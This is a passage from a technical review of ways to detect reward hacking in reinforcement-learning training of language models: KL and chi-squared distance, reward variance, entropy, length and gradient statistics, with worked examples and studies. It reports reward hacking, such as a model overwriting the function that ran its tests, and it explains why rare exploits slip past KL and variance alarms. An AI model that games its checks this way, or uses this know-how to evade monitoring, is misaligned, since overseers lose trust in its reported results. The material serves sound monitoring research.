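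KL divergence also can't be compared directly across optimisers, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n did for the same gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that policy changes unrelated to the reward still add KL, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably raising the gold score. Its effect was therefore like that of stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. KL was a fairly steady guide within one method and one reward model, where policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL.

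Later work extended the curves but still needed an outside measurement to calibrate them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better as the outside measurement, in place of a gold score, and found that the formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic in KL.

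Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, each possible output has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given prompt makes a share $p$ of all outputs relevant. A policy within $K$ nats of its starting point, using $M$ comparisons, can improve the true reward by at most

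$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ term arises because such a policy can do little better than choose the best of about $e^K$ random outputs. The $M$ term comes from the data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs and contain no information about the rest. Once $K$ passes the $M$ term, further divergence cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimising the proxy. With $p = 1$, using 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) raises that point only from about 7 nats to about 13.

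They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, though plain $\log M$ did almost as well at 0.990. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the two larger proxies. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled outputs, without reinforcement learning or human preferences. Also, nobody can read $p$ from a log. The result is a good argument against copying a KL limit from another project, but it doesn't provide a replacement. It also has no direct counterpart for a reward from unit tests, because there are no comparisons to count.

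### Hacks that cost almost no divergence

Suppose the starting model produces a particular exploit once in a million outputs, and training raises that to one in a hundred while leaving the relative probabilities of all other outputs alone. With $q = 10^{-6}$ and $p = 0.01$, the formula from the two-action example gives

$$D_{\text{KL}} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} = 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

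If the exploit receives a reward of 1,000 and other outputs average 0, the mean reward rises by 10. A KL penalty with weight 0.1 would subtract 0.008 from that. The divergence does not depend on the size of the reward, so an exploit that received a reward of 1 would produce the same divergence.

The logged figure would be noisy too. Each exploit contributes about 9.2 nats to the estimate and every other rollout contributes about −0.01, so the average depends on how many exploits happen to be sampled. A batch of 512 rollouts would contain about five on average, and the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.04 nats, half the true value. Plotting the largest log-ratio in each batch would make the exploit conspicuous, but it would also highlight a correct answer that the starting model produced just as rarely.

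*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, if the reward has a heavy tail. The paper writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability $\bar F(x)$ of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{sx}\bar F(x)$ grows without limit for every $s > 0$. If the proxy rewards of the starting model's outputs have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a policy with mean proxy reward above $M$ and KL divergence from the starting model below $\varepsilon$.

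The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of outputs that score above $t$ to $c/t$. Each of these outputs scores at least $t$, so the mean reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. The divergence is at most about $(c/t)\ln(1/\bar F(t))$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. For example, if $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, a gain of at least 10 requires a divergence of 0.15 nats with a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0024 nats with a threshold of 100,000. If the tail is exponential, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, the same construction requires close to 10 nats however high the threshold is.

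A light-tailed utility can't change much when the KL budget is tiny. So if the proxy reward's heavy tail comes from the error, the proxy reward can soar while the true utility stays about the same. But Kwa and his co-authors also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility without bound if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit.

It is less clear how often the bad case occurs. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked normally distributed. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. A policy that used the best text they found in 1 per cent of its outputs would have moved 13.35 nats from the starting model and raised mean reward by only about 0.02. That gain is too small for an optimiser to pursue at such a distance, although a better search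 might find text that is easier to exploit. However, the assumption that a proxy's errors are independent of true quality looks doubtful. Gold scores fell in the 2022 experiments, which shouldn't happen with independent, light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the outputs a proxy overrates tend to be bad ones.

The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists, and training may never reach it. GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so one exploit among eight otherwise equal rollouts gets an advantage of about 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 1,000. Capping the checker's reward at 1 rules out the theorem's extreme case, since a hack in 1 per cent of outputs can then add at most 0.01 to the mean reward. But a hack that rare can still do serious harm, such as deleting a customer's database, while barely moving the KL curve.

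One response is to choose a measure of distance that reacts more strongly to rare outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu_\pi$, the policy's occupancy measure, is the list of action frequencies from Karwowski and colleagues' geometric argument, scaled to sum to 1. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. In the one-in-a-million example, the KL divergence is 0.082 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

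Their theorem turns this into a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

To complete the example, suppose that ordinary differences in quality have variance 1 and count equally in both rewards, and that the exploit has average true quality. The exploit adds another 1 to the variance of the proxy, so the proxy's standard deviation is 1.41 and $r$ is 0.71. The gain of 10 is then 7.07 standard deviations. The penalty term is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 100}$, also 7.07, so the improvement guaranteed by the theorem is zero, which matches the actual improvement. Someone looking only at the proxy gain of seven standard deviations and the KL of 0.082 would have concluded that true quality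 had improved.

The true reward has certainly risen if the right-hand side is positive, but the policy may or may not be hacking if it is negative. The guarantee also depends on $r$, which a developer can get only by scoring some of the base policy's outputs for true quality.

Measuring distance by occupancy rather than by actions matters when early actions affect later states. In a simulator of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Over five seeds, a KL penalty on actions gave a median true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600, while a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47,600. For a chatbot that answers once, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, and the chi-squared penalty scored only slightly higher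 than KL, 16.94 against 16.81. These figures use the best penalty weight of each type, judged by true reward, and they measure prevention of reward hacking rather than detection. Using occupancy divergence as an alarm would also require training a separate network to estimate it in most environments, as Laidlaw and his co-authors did.

### Large distances in honest runs

No measure of distance from the starting model depends on whether the new behaviour is good. An alarm based on distance can therefore work only if reward hacking moves the policy further, or in a different direction, than learning the intended task does.

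Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, framed detection as a comparison with a trusted policy. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies across four environments: traffic control, pandemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. One abrupt case was the highway on-ramp blocking described earlier, where small networks merged their cars into the traffic and only networks above a certain size stopped them on the ramp. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have given little warning, so Pan and his co-authors proposed an anomaly-detection task. A detector is given a trusted policy of moderate performance and must decide whether another policy is aberrant, without raising too many false alarms on benign ones. They released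 the task for the traffic and pandemic environments, with several baseline detectors.

The trusted policy adds outside knowledge, because somebody has judged its behaviour acceptable, but that judgement doesn't show which departures from the behaviour are bad. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks typically shot less, flew better and survived much longer, and their true score, the ordinary game score, went up. A detector that flagged every agent unlike the small, clumsy ones would have flagged these better agents.

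*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a study posted online in 2026, tested this question directly by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to play the word-guessing game Wordle. The game used a fixed list of 156 words so that the exact probability of every guess was available. The proxy reward was higher for a right letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. The true score was higher for games solved in fewer turns. A policy counted as a hacker if it scored higher than a common ancestor on the proxy and lower on the true score.

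The author recorded 2,000 games by an honest policy, A, which made a random guess 15 per cent of the time, and asked how well these games represented other policies. For each game, the importance weight is the probability that the new policy would make the same guesses, divided by the probability that the logging policy would. This is the ratio that GRPO clips, multiplied over a whole game. The effective sample size, as a share of the $N$ games, is

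$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of games, is 1 if all the weights are equal and 0.25 if one game out of four carries all the weight. In a large enough sample it approaches $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's games from the logged ones. It is therefore another way of expressing the distance that Laidlaw and his co-authors recommend.

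The last column below gives the share of each policy's guesses that had a probability of only about 0.001 under A, the minimum that random exploration guarantees.

| Policy | ESS | Share of guesses at the exploration floor |
|---|---|---|
| Benign drift: same reward as A, other training settings | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, not hacking at the end | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Worse on both proxy and true score | 0.12 | 0.12 |
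| Benign improver | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Hacker, solves 12.5% of games | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Hacker, solves 24% of games | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Hacker, solves 64.5% of games | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Effective sample size (ESS) separated the drift policy from the hackers, but it would also have flagged the improver, the best player in the experiment. The improver had a true score of 0.527, against 0.245 for the ancestor, yet its ESS of 0.03 was below the 0.05 threshold that the author had set in advance for trusting the logs. The policy that had simply got worse had an ESS of 0.12 and passed.

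The author then looked for a benign policy that was as far from A as a hacker was, measuring distance by the variance of the importance weights. Two of the hackers had no match, because making the drift policy random enough to reach the same variance also ruined its play. The third hacker solved more games than A but took longer over them. The drift policy at a lower sampling temperature came close to this hacker's variance, with a ratio of 0.84, and beat A on the true score. The author split the logged games into 20 subsets and compared six diagnostics on them: ESS, the entropy of the weights, the share of weight in the top 1 per cent of games, the estimated proxy score, the largest weight and the variance.

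ESS, entropy and the top-1-per-cent share each separated the two policies perfectly. But to count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic also had to correlate more strongly with the estimated gap between proxy and true score than with the variance, by a margin of 0.15. None of the six diagnostics met this requirement. ESS came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 when it needed 0.50.

This is a fair negative result, but the test was weak in two ways. The author estimated the hacker's gap from the same importance weights that had collapsed, so the estimate was unreliable. The match may also have been poorer than the ratio suggests. Importance weights should average 1 for any policy. If two policies have similar variances but very different effective sample sizes, their average weights in the sample must differ. This probably means that the logged games missed much of what the hacker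 does, making the estimate of its distance too low. If so, the perfect separation may reflect a difference in distance.

The share of guesses at the exploration floor looks more promising. It was at most 0.05 for the benign policies, including the distant improver, and at least 0.15 for the hackers. In effect, it measures whether a policy has taken up moves that the old policy would almost never make, rather than changed its preferences among familiar ones. The author calls this a candidate pattern and notes that it would fail for a hacker whose exploit uses familiar moves or an honest player who prefers unfamiliar ones.

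One policy in the data is hard to classify. It was initially certified as a hacker, but the certification failed to replicate because its true score had not really fallen. It therefore isn't a hacker by the study's criterion, yet it had an effective sample size (ESS) of 0.00 and a floor share of 0.12, so a complete collapse in ESS isn't unique to hackers. The policy might still count as a hacker under a looser definition that includes any behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the goal.

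All of these comparisons come from a single seed, and the way the hackers were made may be a larger limitation. None of the seven GRPO runs on flawed proxies ended in a hacking policy, though one hacked for a while, so the author made the hackers by distillation, training the model to imitate thousands of example moves from a scripted player that exploited the proxy. Distillation can teach a model moves that it would almost never have tried, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce moves that the policy samples, so the hacks it finds are likely to begin among moves that are at least somewhat familiar to the model. If so, the Wordle study may overstate both the collapse in effective sample size and the floor share that a real training run would show.

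Distance is also harder to interpret in ordinary language-model training because the outputs are longer. A game of Wordle has at most six turns, while a written solution may have hundreds of tokens, each contributing a factor to the importance weight. If each token has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 and the factors are independent, then after 500 tokens $1+\chi^2$ is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, and the effective sample size is about 0.007 of the actual sample size. At that length, a slight and harmless change of style would look as far from the starting model as a hack.

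## Do reward curves, entropy and response length change in a telling way?

Practitioners also treat a sudden jump in reward, a change in its variance, a collapse in entropy, or longer and more repetitive outputs as warning signs of reward hacking. Hacking can plausibly cause each of these changes but, as with distance from the starting model, a change is a useful alarm only if training without hacking on the same task doesn't also produce it.

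### Reward jumps

An exploit can make the reward jump because one trick often works on every problem. *Steering RL Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment in which the open-weight model Qwen3-4B earned reward for solving programming problems. The model could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. It learned to do so within about 80 to 100 steps in every run the researchers observed, and it hacked 79 per cent of the time in the evaluation environment.

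Honest learning can produce the same shape. In the earlier two-action example, the exact gradient raises the probability $p$ of the rewarded action at the rate $2p^2(1-p)^2$, so progress is slow while the action is rare. It takes 21.7 units of time for $p$ to rise from 0.02 to 0.10, but only 13.3 to rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The reward curve looks flat and then rises sharply, whether the rewarded action repairs the bug or deletes the test.

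Hacking doesn't always cause a jump. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), hacking responses gradually became more common before they dominated.

### Reward variance and rewards with two peaks

If some rollouts use an exploit and others don't, their rewards may spread out. rlwatch, a small open-source Python library that monitors training metrics and sends alerts, checks for this. According to its documentation page *Reward hacking proxy*, by default it skips 50 warm-up steps, measures the reward variance over the next 20 and uses the result as a fixed baseline. It issues a warning when the variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert at six times.

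The rule works badly for pass/fail rewards, because their variance, $p(1-p)$ for a pass rate of $p$, never exceeds 0.25.

| Baseline pass rate | Baseline variance | Three times baseline | Pass rate that triggers the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.0588 | 0.063 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.1425 | 0.172 |
| 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.2700 | none |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.7500 | none |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.0588 | 0.937, on the way down |

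The warning can't fire from any baseline between about 0.092 and 0.908, such as 0.10, even if the policy goes on to hack every rollout. From a baseline of 0.02, it fires once the pass rate reaches about 0.063, so a model that learns to solve 7 per cent of its problems without hacking sets it off. With 64 rollouts per step and a true pass rate of 0.02, chance alone also sets it off at about one step in a hundred, because five passes are enough.

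rlwatch recommends a higher multiplier for sparse pass/fail rewards. A multiplier of five would delay the warning in the first row until the pass rate reached 0.11, but it would also prevent any warning from baselines between about 0.053 and 0.947.

The baseline can also be collected too late. In the format-only run described at the start, reward had reached its maximum by step 60, so much of the baseline would have come from a policy that had already lost most of its arithmetic ability.

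The variance rule does better when rewards have no cap. The earlier exploit earned a reward of 1,000 in 1 per cent of outputs but moved the KL divergence by only 0.082 nats. If ordinary rewards have a variance of 1, this exploit raises the variance to about 9,900. A variance alarm can therefore detect rare, extreme hacks that barely change the KL divergence.

rlwatch's second check looks for two peaks. It collects up to 200 individual rewards and applies Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a sample departs from having a single peak. A pass/fail reward has two peaks by construction, so an honest run with a fair mix of passes and failures can trigger the alarm. The test makes more sense for graded rewards, although a mixture of easy and hard prompts can produce two peaks there too. If every rollout adopts the exploit, only one peak remains.

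### A test against human judgement in image generation

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, checked three indicators against human judgement. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on four reward models: CLIP and ICT, which score how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS and HP, which predict human preference. Human experts judged that hacking caused by HPS began at step 200, with symptoms such as excessive colour saturation and vertical stripes.

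The figures below come from 50 images per step for a single prompt. Ba and colleagues give a separate KL value for each reward, so each value presumably measures the divergence between distributions of reward scores rather than the policy's overall divergence from its starting model.

| Statistic | Reward | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | ICT | 0.784 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
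| Mean | CLIP | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.159 |
| Mean | HPS | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| Mean | HP | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| KL | ICT | 5.96 | 13.88 | 5.90 | 8.01 | 9.63 |
| KL | CLIP | 5.54 | 19.42 | 4.98 | 13.18 | 18.06 |
| KL | HPS | 9.19 | 19.98 | 5.33 | 13.09 | 19.60 |
| KL | HP | 4.81 | 14.19 | 6.22 | 11.05 | 11.33 |

The mean rewards showed no break at step 200. HPS, which the experts blamed, fell slightly instead of rising, and CLIP's curve looked the most suspicious. The standard deviations were no more helpful. Between steps 100 and 200, ICT's went from 0.124 to 0.118, CLIP's from 0.043 to 0.042 and HP's from 0.0011 to 0.0012.

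KL jumped at step 200 for all four rewards. It rose proportionally least for HPS, by a factor of 2.2 compared with 3.5 for CLIP, so the jump didn't show which reward was responsible. By step 300, three of the four KL values were below their step 100 levels, although the hacking had not stopped. An alarm at step 200 would have been correct in this run, but without a benign control run we can't tell how often KL jumps when there is no hacking.

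Differences between prompts make the curves harder still to read. At step 300, Ba and colleagues found these mean rewards for three prompts:

| Reward | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 0.868 | 0.811 | 0.910 |
| CLIP | 0.221 | 0.142 | 0.296 |
| HPS | 0.245 | 0.266 | 0.275 |
| HP | 0.780 | 0.781 | 0.781 |

The highest and lowest CLIP scores differed by 0.154, more than the 0.129 that CLIP fell over 400 steps on one prompt. The standard deviations also varied, ranging from 0.06 to 0.09 for ICT and from 0.007 to 0.010 for HPS. Each training step samples new prompts, so a change in the curve may only reflect a change of prompts.

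Ba and colleagues conclude that these statistics cannot support a reliable detector. That is slightly too strong, because averaging over prompts reduces the noise. If the three prompts are typical, a batch of 64 would have a standard error of about 0.01 in mean CLIP score, and the fall of 0.068 between steps 100 and 300 would be easy to see. Using the same prompts each time would remove this noise altogether. Even with these changes, we couldn't tell whether the change in score was good or which reward had caused it.

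The setting also differs from language-model training because the trainer passed gradients directly through the reward models instead of reinforcing sampled outputs. The comparison over time covers only one prompt.

### Entropy, length and repetition when the model grades itself

In the two-action example, entropy followed the same path whether the policy was repairing bugs or deleting tests. The *Detectors* page of rlwatch lists a default alarm that fires when entropy stays below 1.0 for 50 steps in a row. The two-action policy's entropy never exceeds 0.693 nats, so it would trigger that alarm in both cases.

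*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where falling entropy is practically the objective. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) normally checks answers against a known solution. The unsupervised version rewards the model for agreeing with itself or being confident. With majority voting, for instance, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer is the most common one among the rollouts for that prompt.

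If the majority answer has probability $p$, fully optimising one round with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ would raise it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $\beta = 1$, $p'$ is 0.64. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Repeated rounds push the probability towards 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same. In a related experiment with a confidence reward, He and colleagues trained on 25 maths problems one at a time. In 22 cases, training made the model surer of its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. It changed whether the top answer was correct in only three.

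On a set of about 17,000 problems, training with majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat training with true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Entropy fell in both runs, faster with majority voting, but it was already falling while the model improved. An observer could judge whether entropy was falling too fast only by comparing it with a matched run that used true answers.

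Length and repetition were more informative, because we can predict from the reward formula how they should change. One reward was the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an output. If each token has probability 0.9, an output of 10 tokens gets a reward of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens gets 0.00003. As expected, the model learned to write answers that were too short.

Two other rewards favoured low average entropy per token and high average log-probability per token, respectively. Under both, the model padded its outputs with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and so improves the average. For example, if a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 0.5 nats, adding 400 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats lowers the average to 0.108. Majority voting and a fifth reward, which favoured next-token distributions far from uniform, degraded more slowly and showed neither pattern.

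The designer of a length monitor needs to know whether reward hacking will make answers longer or shorter. Reward models trained on human preferences often favour long answers, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that policies inflate their answers to exploit this. But a model may also write more because it has learned to work through hard problems. Wang and colleagues say that monitoring individual features such as length is useful for known weaknesses, but they compare it to "whack-a-mole" as a general strategy. Measuring repetition requires the rollout text, although a program can count repeated phrases without judging the content.

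The diagnostics that showed when self-graded training had gone wrong all needed an answer key. Reward Accuracy compares the self-assigned reward with the reward the key would give, and Label Accuracy checks whether the majority answer is correct. Ground Truth Reward and accuracy on test problems also depend on the key. The majority-vote reward, entropy, response length and KL divergence can be computed without it.

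He et al. also propose a Model Collapse Step, which predicts how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They list it as needing no ground truth, but they define it as the step at which Reward Accuracy falls below 1 per cent, and computing that accuracy requires the correct answers.

A saturated reward could not replace checking answers against a key. In all three seeds with 32 training problems, the majority-vote reward approached 1 without a collapse, while all three seeds with 512 problems collapsed. In another run with 32 problems, almost all the initial majority answers were wrong and the model became more confident in them, yet its scores on separate maths tests improved.

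### Training statistics compared with outside judges

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, compared a broader set of statistics with helpfulness ratings from two outside judges, a Claude model and an OpenAI model, which each scored answers from 1 to 10. The models being trained were about the size of GPT-2 and were trained against a reward model that had learned from human preferences. For each of 64 prompts, Abahana compared the answers at successive checkpoints and classified each transition by whether the reward-model score and the Claude score rose or fell.

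| Reward-model score | Claude score | Label | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 99 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |
| No change | No change | Conservative stagnation | 748 |
| Only one changed | | Mixed | 724 |

A separate label, evaluator gaming, marks transitions where the two judges moved in opposite directions. This happened in 75 of the 1,920 transitions.

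The first four counts are close to 112, the number expected for each if the two scores moved independently and were equally likely to rise or fall. Each judge also rated each answer only once, so noise in a single rating could cause an ordinary transition to be counted as hacking. Requiring a change of at least 0.2 points reduced the hacking count from 127 to 86.

Abahana argues that hacking is concentrated in particular prompts, because it occurred more than once on 38 of the 64. But 127 hacking transitions scattered at random over 64 prompts would also give about 38 prompts with two or more. Some of the examples do look like real hacking. In one, the reward rose while both judges' scores dropped sharply, as an answer about tax software began recommending products called "UberTax" and "LyftTax".

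Average scores concealed hacking in 16 of the 30 checkpoint transitions with matched prompts. Each of the 16 contained at least one hacking answer but received another label based on its average scores. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar problem with a different failure, unstable training of tool-using agents. Extreme updates built up in contexts involving tools while loss, reward, entropy and overall KL remained stable.

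Abahana then trained a logistic regression to predict hacking from measurements taken before each transition. It ranked a randomly chosen hacking transition above a randomly chosen non-hacking one 82 per cent of the time. At the chosen threshold, it caught 79 per cent of the hacks, but only 17 per cent of its alarms were correct. In a test set of 576 transitions, that is about 180 alarms for 30 real hacks.

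The strongest predictor of hacking was a high previous Claude score, with a standardised coefficient of 0.96. A low previous reward-model score also predicted it (−0.43). Both results follow partly from how hacking was labelled, because a high Claude score has more room to fall and a low reward-model score has more room to rise. Both sets of inputs that Abahana tested included judge scores, so the result doesn't show how well training statistics alone could predict hacking.

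The coefficients for drift (KL, −0.28) and the reward model's uncertainty (−0.16) were both negative, the opposite of what the usual warnings imply. Uncertainty was measured by how much the reward model's score varied when random parts of the network were switched off. Longer answers predicted more hacking (0.48), repetition predicted less (−0.34), and two measures of word diversity had opposite signs. These inputs overlap, so the individual signs mean little, but none of them supports a simple rule such as "high drift means hacking". The direct correlation between hacking and the length of the new answer was only 0.083.

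The random split also put transitions from the same prompts and runs in both the training and test data, so accuracy on a new run could be lower.

### Which alarms suit which hacks

A developer who knows how the reward could go wrong can choose a curve to match.

| Known hack | Useful signal | Honest change that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers earn more | Length falls as reward rises | The model learns to be concise |
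| Long answers earn more | Length rises with reward | Hard problems need longer reasoning |
| Predictable text earns more | Repetition rises and entropy falls | Code, tables or fixed formats |
| A rare exploit earns a huge, uncapped reward | Variance or the largest reward rises | A change in the mix of prompts |
| An exploit passes a pass/fail test | No reliable one among these | Any newly learned skill |

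The false-alarm rate of most of these signals is unknown, because the image and self-grading studies did not measure how often an alarm on KL, entropy or length would fire across healthy runs. Abahana's model raised five false alarms for every correct one, which is discouraging because it also had access to judge scores. That rate may still be acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to read twenty outputs, roughly what rlwatch recommends, but it would be far too high for a system that stops training automatically.

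## What do gradient and optimiser statistics add?

Gradient and optimiser statistics describe the size, direction and noisiness of the policy's updates, whereas reward, entropy, length and KL divergence describe its outputs. They can show how the quantity that training increases differs from the reward as coded. There is less evidence that they can reveal hacking. In one published run, the gradient grew as hacking began, but gradients also grow during ordinary learning.

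### What the optimiser records

A standard log includes the norm of the whole gradient $g_t$ at each step $t$, while a per-layer norm covers only one layer's part of it. Many trainers then clip the gradient, scaling it down to a fixed norm if it exceeds that limit. (This is separate from GRPO's clip on probability ratios.) With a limit of 1.0, gradients of norm 3 and norm 30 both have norm 1.0 after clipping, so only the norm before clipping distinguishes them.

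Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter. The first moment $m$ averages recent gradients and the second moment $v$ averages their squares:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ averages over roughly the last ten steps and $v$ over roughly the last thousand.

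The update norm is the length of $\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}$, and it can behave quite differently from the gradient norm. If every gradient were ten times larger, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ would both be ten times larger and the update would hardly change. A sudden change in gradient size does affect the update temporarily, because $m$ adapts faster than $v$. If one parameter's gradient has long been steady at 1 and jumps to 3, its update grows to about 2.6 times the old size after 30 steps and is back to 1.2 times the old size after 1,000 steps. This temporary increase occurs regardless of what the policy has started to learn.

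Two further statistics compare signal with noise. The cosine between successive gradients, $g_t \cdot g_{t-1} / (\lVert g_t\rVert \lVert g_{t-1}\rVert)$, is near 1 when successive batches push the parameters the same way and near 0 when noise dominates. The gradient noise scale comes from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, who define its simple form as

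$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2},$$

where $G$ is the true gradient over all the data and $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of single-example gradients around it. The squared norm of a gradient from $B$ examples is $|G|^2 + \text{tr}(\Sigma)/B$ on average, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns. If it is $n_1$ with $B_1$ examples and $n_2$ with a larger number $B_2$, then

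$$\text{tr}(\Sigma) \approx \frac{B_1B_2\,(n_1-n_2)}{B_2-B_1}, \qquad |G|^2 \approx n_2 - \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{B_2}.$$

For example, if the squared gradient norm is 0.50 with 64 examples and 0.15 with 512, then $|G|^2$ is 0.1, $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is 25.6 and the noise scale is 256. When several processors share a batch, the trainer can get both measurements with almost no extra computation by taking the norm before and after it averages gradients across processors. The estimates are noisy, so McCandlish and his co-authors smooth $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ and $|G|^2$ separately before dividing the first by the second. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) used batches of 64 and 1 and averaged over 4,096 batches.

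The cosine and the noise scale contain much the same information. If the parameters barely move between two independent batches of size $B$, the cosine is about $1/(1+\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}}/B)$, or 0.67 in the example with $B = 512$. In GRPO, batch size should be measured in groups rather than rollouts, because rollouts for the same prompt share a baseline and aren't independent.

The noise scale is meant to predict the largest useful batch size, and its predictions were accurate to within about an order of magnitude on tasks from image classification to the computer game Dota 2. It tended to rise during training as models improved, was roughly a thousand times larger for Dota than for Atari games, and changed with the learning rate. A rising noise scale is therefore normal, and its level in one project doesn't show what level to expect in another. McCandlish and colleagues also tried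 rescaling the gradients with Adam's second moment before calculating the noise scale, with mixed results.

### Learning a skill and learning an exploit

In the two-action example, the gradient is the same whether the rewarded action repairs the bug or deletes the test. Let $z$ be the rewarded action's logit, here the logarithm of its odds, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The mean reward is $p$, and its gradient is

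$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

GRPO's normalisation changes the size of this gradient. For pass/fail rewards, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives, the advantages depend only on the share of rollouts that pass. In a large group that share is close to $p$, so a pass gets $A^+ = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $A^- = -\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Raising $z$ changes the log-probability of the rewarded action at the rate $1-p$ and that of the other action at the rate $-p$. The average gradient is therefore

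$$p\,A^+(1-p) + (1-p)\,A^-(-p) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The noise scale also has a simple form in this case. With baseline $p$, one rollout contributes $(1-p)^2$ to the gradient if it takes the rewarded action and $p^2$ if it doesn't. These contributions have variance $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$, and dividing by their squared mean gives a noise scale of $(1-2p)^2/(p(1-p))$.

| Pass rate $p$ | Plain gradient | After GRPO's normalisation | Noise scale |
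|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 47 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.30 | 7.1 |
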